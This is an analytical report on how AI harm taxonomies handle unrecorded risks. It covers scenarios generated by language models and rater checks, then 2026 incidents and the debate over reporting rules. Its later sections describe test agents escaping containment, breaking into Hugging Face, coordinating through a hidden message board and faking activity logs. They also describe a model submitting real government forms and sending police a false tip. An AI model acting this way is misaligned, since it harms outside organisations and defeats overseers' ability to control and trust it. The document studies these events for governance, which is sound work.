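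Carlucci and colleagues doubt that this approach is possible yet for loss of control. There is no accepted way to divide the risk into steps, no catastrophic case to learn from, and no reliable test of a model's tendency to behave dangerously. Wisakanto and colleagues would still assign a broad band and record their reasons. Their approach seems better for deciding which risks to include, because critics can correct a stated guess, but it is a poor basis for ranking risks whose bands overlap.

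Capability tests can also help to rule paths to harm in or out. If a path needs a model to plan a month's work without help, a developer can test whether the model can do so. A positive result shows that the hazard exists, but not how likely anyone is to be harmed. Negative results are less reassuring than they used to be. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often recognise when they are being tested, so tests could miss dangerous capabilities.

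### When to stop, and what nobody has thought of

The number of paths has no natural limit. The payment example has two commands, each of which can go wrong in four ways. A more realistic agent might have ten commands. If each of these could also go wrong in four ways, each failure could arise in five situations, and each situation had four possible causes, the analyst would have 10 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 800 scenarios to consider for one small company.

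Literature reviewers can stop at saturation, but hazard analysts control the number of hazards mostly by choosing how much detail to include. Leveson and Thomas suggest grouping hazards if there are more than about seven to ten, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately kept their model of the AI company simple. Both choices are practical, but they lose detail, as merging codes does in a review. A broad hazard such as "the agent makes an incorrect payment" could hide the difference between paying twice and paying after an order to stop.

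The best protection is a record of what the analysts assumed and left out. Leveson and Thomas advise documenting any losses that the analysis excludes, and Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to document the assumptions behind each estimate. If the record shows that the wholesaler didn't consider its suppliers, a regulator can object to an omission that the list of hazards alone wouldn't reveal.

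Documentation can't reveal a risk that nobody thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks can't be foreseen and recommend leaving a margin for them in the overall assessment. A developer can also pay testers to explore a system without a fixed list of dangers, then add what they find to the threat models. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, Amazon and G42 suggested that testing might reveal new risks and NVIDIA mentioned testing for emerging ones, but no company committed to a process for finding new types of risk. Workers, members of the public and even language models can also write scenarios, and may start from losses that a company's own analysts wouldn't have listed.

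## Generating scenarios before harms are recorded

A scenario writer starts with an ordinary situation, such as a nurse using an AI agent to sort test results, and imagines what could go wrong. Specialists do something similar in hazard analysis, but writing a scenario doesn't require a system diagram or engineering training, so almost anyone can do it. The harm also doesn't need to have happened to anyone or appeared in an earlier paper, so the method appeals to people who want a taxonomy to cover unrecorded harms.

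### Failures of imagination

In 2020, the AI conference NeurIPS began asking researchers to state how their work might cause harm. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford read the statements in 35 of that year's papers for *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020). Many researchers treated harm as something that happens only in war or mass disasters, blamed future users, or suggested that theoretical work was exempt.

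Boyarskaya and her co-authors borrowed the term "failure of imagination" from the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who used it for ideas of the future that are too simple to capture how complex events will be. They thought the literature on harm encouraged such failures because it concentrated on allocative and representational harms. They also warned that a checklist can narrow what its users think of.

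One alternative to relying on documented harms is to ask what a system lets people do, who it affects, including people who never use it, and how harm could follow. For example, developers first built some general sentiment-detection tools to assess product reviews, and others later used them to predict suicidal intent. A list of harms drawn up for the first use would have been little help in identifying the harms of the second.

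Boyarskaya and colleagues did not specify how to generate scenarios, and later teams built tools that use language models to do it. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several of these tools. One of them, AHA!, which Olteanu helped develop, generates examples of harm for each group of people a system could affect.

### 8,356 scenarios from 2,078 job tasks

La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, used a language model to build a whole taxonomy. They argue that taxonomies based on literature inherit the scope of earlier research, while incident databases contain only harms that somebody noticed and made public. They started instead from 2,078 computer-based tasks in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, covering 209 jobs, including acute care nurse and manager.

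For each task, they used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate up to five ways that using an AI agent could go wrong. Their prompt described the three layers from the DeepMind group's 2023 work (capability, human interaction and systemic impact) so that the scenarios would cover more than technical faults. The model generated 8,356 scenarios, about four per task, and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent assisted or replaced a worker.

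The team then added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from a study in which researchers tested a group of live agents. These 233 real cases made up less than 3% of the combined set. To sort the set, the team started from the incident taxonomy by Li and colleagues and created new categories for scenarios that didn't fit. The resulting taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories.

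They compared the 15 categories with ten earlier classifications, including those by Shelby and colleagues, CSET and the MIT AI Risk Repository. The table shows eight of the categories.

| Category | Generated scenarios | Earlier classifications with a full match |
|---|---|---|
| Erroneous actions | 2,558 | 2 of 10 |
| Operational failures | 744 | 0 |
| Physical risks | 467 | 7 |
| Discriminatory outcomes | 350 | 9 |
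| Psychological and social risks | 339 | 6 |
| Strategic failures | 293 | 0 |
| Societal functioning risks | 34 | 7 |
| Manipulative behaviour | 8 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 15 categories had a full match in at least one earlier classification. The other two, operational and strategic failures, mostly concern damage to the employer. The lack of a full match for these two matters to a company assessing its own agents, but critics of literature reviews are usually concerned about a different gap. None of the 15 categories is devoted to loss of control.

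None of the 8,356 model-generated scenarios fell under "Geopolitical and security risks", a category that came entirely from records of real incidents. The main text doesn't break the real incidents down by category, so a reader can't tell how many of the other 14 categories describe something that has already happened.

The method did better on "capability erosion", in which workers lose skills or stop checking what an agent produces. It accounts for 1,782 scenarios, 97% of them about agents that assist people. Li and colleagues had coded over-reliance only once among 499 incidents, so the scenarios drew attention to a harm that incident records barely show. But researchers already knew about it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on research on automation to argue that long use of AI weakens the abilities people need to oversee it.

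The number of scenarios in a category doesn't show how common the harm is, as La Malfa and colleagues warn. The number depends partly on the prompt, which told the model to consider how people interact with agents. The team also says that so few scenarios concern society as a whole because working task by task left little room for large-scale harm.

### What the plausibility scores measured

To check the scenarios, the team recruited 45 workers from ten of the occupations, and each rated ten scenarios about their own job. The 450 ratings cover about 100 scenarios, just over 1% of the set. A second language model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the whole set.

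| Measure (out of 5) | Workers | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 4.03 | 4.81 |
| Connection to the task | 3.94 | 4.60 |
| Originality | 2.96 | 1.80 |
| Rarity | 3.00 | 1.28 |

Workers rated the scenarios as believable and moderately original. The model rated them as more believable and much less original than the workers did. The team suggests this is probably because the model recognised patterns from its training data. They also ask whether some risks are so new that a language model would struggle to suggest them.

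The team also had GPT-4o rate 370 of the scenarios again. The two models rarely gave the same score, but they agreed on whether plausibility was high, middling or low 98.9% of the time. High agreement was likely even by chance, because almost every scenario scored highly. Two judges who each gave high marks to a random 99% of scenarios would agree about 98% of the time.

Plausibility scores can also favour familiar harms. The scoring guide for AI scenarios in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) gives 4 out of 5 to harms that are "consistent with observed trends". A harm with no precedent would be unlikely to get that score, however good the argument for it. A team that discarded all low-scoring scenarios could therefore reintroduce the preference for documented harms that it had set out to avoid.

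### Repetition and gaps in model-written risks

Language models learn from the same papers and news stories that reviewers collect, so they may reproduce the emphasis of those sources. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024) tested this with 514 descriptions of AI systems from news articles. They asked each model for one harm per description and compared these with the harms in the articles. They also trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, on thousands of other harms from the news.

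| Type of harm | News articles | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 41.8% |
| Economic | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 13.9% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 6.4% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Safety of autonomous systems | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

The researchers rated at least 98% of the harms from GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct as very plausible, yet both models left out whole categories. Every risk on a list can be believable while the list still has large gaps. Training on news closed the gaps by shifting the model's emphasis towards that of the news, which has its own biases. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different gaps, but the same test would reveal them.

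Running a model again doesn't necessarily help. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) gave six copies of a model different attitudes to AI, from alarmed to enthusiastic. Each copy listed the consequences of a product, then the consequences of those consequences, for three rounds. The four products included a talking toy and a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative. For the griefbot, an average run produced 110 consequences. Removing the benefits and unclear cases left 58 risks, and removing duplicates left 47.

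The researchers repeated the process 30 times for each product, but few new risks appeared after about 20 runs. The mix of topics hardly changed between runs, with an average similarity above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. Environmental harms were almost absent from the output of all three models they tried.

Seven specialists then read 85 of the risks, covering three of the products, and added 19 more. These included electronic waste from discarded toys and the risk that a child might tell a toy about abuse and no adult would hear of it. The specialists saw representative lists, so some of their additions may have appeared in other runs. Still, as with saturation in a literature review, the levelling off shows only that this model would produce few new risks.

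The specialists also rejected some of the model's risks. One doubted that griefbots could cause a collapse of social cohesion, and others thought some entries were too vague or applied to any AI system.

The model's risks generally scored higher for novelty than those written by people. A panel of 170 experts gave the model's risks average novelty scores of 2.64 to 2.99 out of 5, depending on the product. A separate panel of 120 mostly scored the risks written by people at 2.3 or lower, though it judged them more likely and more severe. The comparison is only approximate because different people rated each set.

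*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of language models' output, reports that each extra essay adds less variety to a collection, and that the decline is faster when a model writes the essays than when people do. A few more human contributors may therefore add more to a taxonomy than another thousand generated scenarios.

Generated scenarios may be more useful for prompting people to think of harms than as a finished list. In the user study reported in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2026), participants who engaged with generated stories spread their answers fairly evenly across 17 types of harm, while 79.1% of the answers from those who didn't concerned privacy and well-being.

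### Stories by people who read and make the news

Researchers often write scenarios themselves. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), for instance, bases a taxonomy partly on its authors' scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a systematic review, found that non-experts alone created the scenarios in only five of 59 works.

For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) asked EU residents to write short stories about how generative AI could harm the news environment in five years' time. They collected 156 stories, 52 each from news consumers, technology workers, and content creators such as journalists and copywriters. They removed 20 that were off topic and 17 that showed signs of AI use or haste, leaving 119.

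The stories covered ten themes, and nearly all mentioned a decline in the quality of news. The researchers found that earlier taxonomies of language models and image generators had not covered the economic pressure on people in the news industry or the moral choices it forces on them. In one story, a journalist has to choose between using an AI tool he considers unreliable and doing slower research himself.

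The DeepMind group had already listed worse jobs and damage to creative work, so job loss was not new. The new element was a worker who knowingly uses a poor tool to keep up. Teaching journalists about AI errors won't prevent much harm if they already know about the errors and have no time to check for them.

A few technology workers wrote about losing control of AI, a harm missing from Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. But nobody mentioned AI's environmental harms, which experts had often raised. Kieslich and colleagues think this may be because their study focused on news. The participants were mostly white and well educated. Before writing, they read a briefing that mentioned inaccuracy and bias, which may have suggested some of the harms they described.

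A broader prompt might avoid some of these problems. *Particip-AI* (2024) presents a survey in which members of the public choose future uses of AI themselves, then consider the harms of developing each one and of not developing it.

### Checking a category before anyone is hurt

Rater agreement is the easiest check to obtain. It can show that a category is clear and that people with relevant experience find it credible, but not that the harm is likely. La Malfa's team asked 26 workers to classify 130 risks, some generated and some from real incidents. They classified 127 using the new taxonomy, 126 using the MIT repository's and 125 using the one by Li and colleagues. The older taxonomies therefore covered almost all the risks, and the new categories mainly made the descriptions more specific. Under the MIT taxonomy, however, 52% of the choices fell in one broad domain.

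When Fröhling and colleagues had three language models sort consequences into risks and benefits, the models' agreement was 0.91, compared with 0.73 for three human annotators. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But agreement among language models is weaker evidence than agreement among people with different backgrounds, because models that learned from similar text can share the same mistakes.

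A demonstrated precursor is better evidence because it shows that part of the path to harm exists. To test capability erosion, a researcher could give half of a group of accountants an AI agent for six months, then ask everyone to find planted errors without help. If the accountants who had used the agent found fewer errors than the others, the study would demonstrate a hazard but not document a harm. The result also might not apply to other workers, such as nurses.

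A single later incident that matches a generated scenario shows that the harm can happen outside a laboratory, but not how often to expect it. For a fair test, a team has to publish the category and the rule for matching incidents to it before the incident occurs. The 222 incidents used to build the workplace taxonomy can't also confirm it. The team could instead freeze a version based only on generated scenarios and count how many of the following year's incidents fit. The missing geopolitical category suggests that some wouldn't fit.

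Gradual harms such as capability erosion may never produce an incident suitable for recording. To confirm capability erosion, a team would need to measure workers' unaided performance over several years and compare it with that of similar workers who don't use agents.

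## AI agents that acted outside their test environments in 2026, and the dispute over waiting for evidence

Taxonomies that cover loss of control long had little to cite except arguments, scenarios and laboratory results. In 2026, two incidents provided documented evidence of at least part of this risk. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. In October, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models in testing had sent visa applications to the US State Department.

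### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the safeguards that normally limit hacking, to measure the most its models could do, but had tried to keep the models off the internet. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. It said all the evidence suggested the models were fixed on solving the test. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers and broke in to get them.

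A later technical report by OpenAI gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| By 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this around the same time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and take it offline |
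| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by another route |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, links it to the intrusion and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's systems, as well as some internal data and four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on other companies' services. The harm was mainly a loss of confidentiality, along with the work of containing and reconstructing the attack. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

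Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI system but did not know which model powered it. The harm was publicly documented for five days before the public learned who had developed the model.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then investigated with OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR found that agents had improvised a message board inside OpenAI's systems, that about 1,200 agents had discovered it, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigation covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and METR and its partner, Redwood Research, agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. The public therefore depends mostly on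 OpenAI's own account of the warning signs in May.

### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the much smaller visa case. Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August.

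Anthropic discovered this in late September, contacted the State Department on 8 October and published a report the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) doesn't name the department. It describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting a sensitive form to a real website. Anthropic judges that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The numbers come from a State Department official cited in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The official said the department had processed none of the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

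This case had no clear victim, though it may have wasted some staff time. Another case that Anthropic disclosed in October had more potential for harm. In July, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. A false tip can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticised the delay.

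### A January breach that surfaced in August

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' activity. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed. These contained a fourth case, from January, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

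An AI agent had broken into a real organisation's systems about six months before the Hugging Face breach. A careful reviewer working that spring would have labelled this risk "anticipated", which fitted the public evidence even though such a break-in had already happened. Whether a harm counts as documented depends partly on when someone looks for it. In this case the records of the break-in were on the developer's computers, where no literature search could have found them.

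### Fitting the events into two taxonomies

Neither Shelby and colleagues' five harm types nor the MIT repository's seven domains came from incidents like these. The table gives the closest category in each taxonomy.

| Event and taxonomy | Closest category | What it would record | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, five harm types | Interpersonal, as a loss of privacy | The people whose accounts the agents used | The company as the main victim, and the agents' escape from OpenAI's controls |
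| Hugging Face, repository | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Misaligned goals, dangerous capabilities and agents working together | The fact that it happened, and who bore the cost |
| Visa forms, five harm types | Societal, as a civic harm, if it fits at all | Misuse of a public service | The model's departure from its task |
| Visa forms, repository | AI system safety, failures and limitations | A system that exceeded its instructions | The fact that a real government office received the forms |

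The repository handles causes better, but it has no label for whether a harm has occurred, so the Hugging Face breach would not change its categories. It also lists cyberattacks under malicious actors, and no malicious human was behind this attack. Filing the breach there would therefore imply a criminal, but a reader who looked only under cyberattacks would miss it if it were filed elsewhere.

The visa case is hard to classify even within the repository's safety domain. If the model mistook the live site for the practice one, the failure was a lack of robustness. If it recognised the live site and went ahead because it had a form to submit, "misaligned goals" fits better. The 20 forms look the same either way, so someone classifying the case would need to see the model's reasoning.

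The AI-generated summary in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, attributes Anthropic's earlier breaches to a "malfunction" caused by badly configured test environments. The environments were misconfigured, because they connected the models to the internet when Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. But calling the breaches a malfunction groups them with ordinary crashes.

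METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* focuses on the agent's behaviour instead of the victim's loss. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and scores each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involve both. The scores capture behaviour that harm taxonomies miss, but a high score doesn't mean that anyone suffered much harm.

### Does a test count as deployment?

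Shelby and colleagues tie harm to a system's "deployment and operation", and under the repository's definition a system is deployed once end users have it. On a strict reading, the research prototype's part in the Hugging Face breach falls outside the definition of harm, since OpenAI never meant to release the prototype. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. OpenAI's first statement calls only the prototype "pre-release", which implies that customers already had GPT-5.6 Sol, though without the settings used in the test.

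If harm is tied to deployment, the same break-in at Hugging Face counts when the agents have been released to customers but not when they are only being tested, a difference that didn't matter to Hugging Face's engineers. Reviewers included deployment on the reasonable assumption that a system can't hurt outsiders until its developer releases it, but an agent that can reach the internet during a test can hurt them before then. A looser reading of the definition, which stresses "operation", would include the breach. The visa forms would probably still not qualify, because they involved hardly any adverse experience.

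Definitions that don't mention deployment are easier to apply to these incidents. Under the CSET framework, the breach is a harm event. The visa applications are at most a harm issue, and only if they could reasonably have caused harm. Li and colleagues would probably include the breach and exclude the applications.

In October, three US agencies published voluntary guidance that goes further. As Hoefer explains, it defines a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator has set. Such action counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. The visa applications look like a control incident, and so do some of the events at OpenAI before July. The guidance also defines a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Both definitions describe hazards, so a database built on them would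 accumulate entries well before one limited to events that harmed someone.

### Below California's reporting threshold

A California law, SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

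Mission Local explains that the duty to report covers a short list of incidents outside evaluations, including physical injury, death and dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model. The breach happened during an evaluation and injured nobody. A spokesperson for the office said the legislature had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The law makes loss of control reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury. The threshold for catastrophic risk is higher, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

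The faked logs make the decision more debatable than it first looks. The enacted text exempts deception in evaluations "designed to elicit" it, but ExploitGym tested hacking, not whether agents would mislead OpenAI, so the exemption may not apply. However, the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and officials could reasonably have doubted that it did.

Even a report to the state might not have helped researchers, because critical incident reports are exempt from the public records law, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill. Officials could use the reports, but researchers building a taxonomy might never see them.

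On 23 July, two representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress and named the Hugging Face breach as an example of the problem it addresses. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would make developers report certain events, including loss of control and models that hide their actions, but only outside "structured testing". As written, it would probably not require a report of the breach. The draft dates from 13 July, before OpenAI or Hugging Face had said anything in public.

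*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI governance think tank GovAI, treats the breach as evidence of wider gaps in the rules. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. GovAI wants reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases, rules on which records companies must keep, and better ways to trace an agent to its developer. Better tracing would have helped in July, when Hugging Face had thousands of recorded events but could not identify who was responsible for them.

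The think tank also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Hoefer points out that a report explaining what engineers knew, and when, is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Lawyers will probably advise their clients to write less unless they have some protection, but too much protection may make it harder for people who have suffered harm to get redress.

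Better rules for the largest developers would still miss many incidents. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) examine a New York law that covers models based on the money and computing power spent on training them. They argue that these criteria are a poor guide to the danger of agents, which depends more on their autonomy, tools and setting. Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, often can't see what happens to the models after release. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal released one, there might be no developer able to report it.

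After Anthropic's October disclosure, a White House task force declared that AI companies must report incidents immediately. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force didn't say in its statement how the government would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

### How much the incidents confirm

The incidents show that agents can act against real organisations without authorisation, that they can get past controls meant to contain them, and that a developer can fail to notice for days or months. People no longer need hypothetical scenarios to argue for these claims. The breach is also an example of multi-agent risk with an outside victim.

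The agents did not cause a catastrophe, and it isn't obvious that the breach was a loss of control in the full sense, which requires that people cannot readily correct or stop the system. The agents acted outside human direction, and when OpenAI shut one route on 5 July, they found another within days of the tests resuming. But OpenAI could have ended the tests at any point, and as far as anyone can tell, the agents were trying to pass them. The agents went unstopped for so long in large part because supervision was weak, and people either did not know what was happening or did not grasp how serious it was.

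The frequency of such incidents is also unclear. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). Anthropic's own search found four serious incidents in about 481 million transcripts, or one per 120 million. Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. The institute had given the model a hacking task, deliberately connected it to the internet and run it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, whereas Anthropic's collection included a lot of work that offered no opportunity for such actions.

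In 2024, eight members of Congress from California opposed SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, now says that events have proved the critics wrong. He is right about people who dismissed agents escaping human control as science fiction. But SB 1047 was largely meant to prevent mass death and crippled infrastructure, and the theft of a set of test answers doesn't show that either is close. Predictions that AI systems will resist shutdown or seize power also need separate evidence. Two of the bill's opponents, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret their position, and Khanna said he would rather regulate AI federally.

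### The case for requiring documented harm

People who want policy to rest on documented harm can point out that others can check the evidence. Hugging Face had logs and OpenAI had transcripts, so each account could be checked against the other. Forecasts can't be checked in this way, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They consider three ways to estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Past frequencies don't help, because there is no suitable set of earlier cases. There is also no theory from which to calculate the chance, as physicists can with an asteroid's path. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as guesswork expressed as a number. They add that a democratic government shouldn't impose costly restrictions based on beliefs that reasonable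 people can reject.

They object to using these probabilities to justify policy, but they don't argue that a taxonomy should leave such risks out. A taxonomy can list a risk without giving it a probability. Still, their argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank an unprecedented catastrophe above a harm that is already happening.

Speculation also lets companies influence which risks people talk about. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that warnings of future catastrophe, many of them from the heads of AI companies, have crowded out discussion of what AI is doing to people and their rights now. If the danger is a property of the model, the people who built the model are the experts on it, and accountability and redress get less attention. They also observe that company taxonomies can shape wider opinion about which risks matter.

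But Domino and Weedon don't propose requiring documentation for inclusion, and such a requirement might not fix the faults they criticize. They think the early coverage of the Hugging Face breach had the same faults as the forecasts, even though the breach was thoroughly documented, because stories about a "rogue" agent drew attention away from the people who had designed and configured the test.

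Companies can still influence how a harm is documented. OpenAI's disclosure of the breach was valuable, but the company also set the limits of the outside investigation and used the announcement to promote its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invite security professionals to apply for access. People who have lost a job or a benefit to a faulty algorithm have no press office to publicise their cases, so a rule that favours well-documented harms may not favour theirs.

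### The case against waiting

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell make the opposing case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but argue that requiring a very high standard of proof leads policymakers to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what is easy to measure and what has happened before. Companies control access to their systems and choose what to disclose. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for better evidence to delay regulation, while they held some of that evidence themselves.

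The January breach fits this argument well, except that there is no sign of concealment. If a regulator had insisted on a documented case that spring, only Anthropic could have found one.

The more serious objection concerns harms too severe to let happen even once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) calls the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they understand a risk may adopt useless or harmful measures, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may be too late to prevent serious damage. Waiting did almost no harm in the case of the visa applications, whereas the first documented case of an engineered pandemic might itself be the catastrophe.

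A hypothetical safeguard that costs $2 million a year and completely removes one risk shows where the two sides differ. If the risk is a $10 million break-in with a 10% chance each year, the expected annual loss is $1 million, and it is reasonable to wait. If it is a $1 trillion disaster with a yearly chance of one in 10,000, the expected loss is $100 million, and waiting would be reckless. But if the chance of that disaster is one in a million, the expected loss is again only $1 million. The decision therefore depends on the disaster's probability as well as its size, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is that nobody can tell whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

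Casper and colleagues have a partial answer, because the policies they recommend are mostly ways of obtaining evidence, such as registering models, letting outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents. These policies cost much less than halting development and are worth having across a wide range of estimates of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued for policies that reduce uncertainty. The two camps disagree more about how to talk about extinction than about what governments should do next.

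### Experiments, simulations and other industries

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers also consider harms that have not yet been observed, but base their predictions on evidence rather than intuition. This evidence could come from sources such as experiments, simulations, adversarial testing or the history of other industries. The report's historical cases include tobacco and energy.

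By this standard, the risk behind the Hugging Face breach would have qualified before July. OpenAI's statement cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute showing that models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. OpenAI also had its own evidence from the May activity, about six weeks before the breach, and the 27 June alert, two weeks before it. Neither would have met a rule that requires harm to an outsider, but both were much stronger evidence than speculation. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It is judging with hindsight, however, and a company that stopped work at every unusual alert would complete very few tests.

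Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Developers run many of the most informative experiments, so this standard could increase reliance on the companies whose influence worries Domino and Weedon. A simulation depends on what its designers thought to include. Historical precedents are easy to choose selectively, since an advocate of early regulation can cite tobacco and an opponent can cite a technology whose feared harms never occurred.

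The middle course includes a risk once someone has demonstrated some of the steps that lead to it, as happened with agents that escape a test environment. It gives much less guidance on the hardest cases, where systems would be so capable that no current experiment resembles them and the evidence is still mainly argument.
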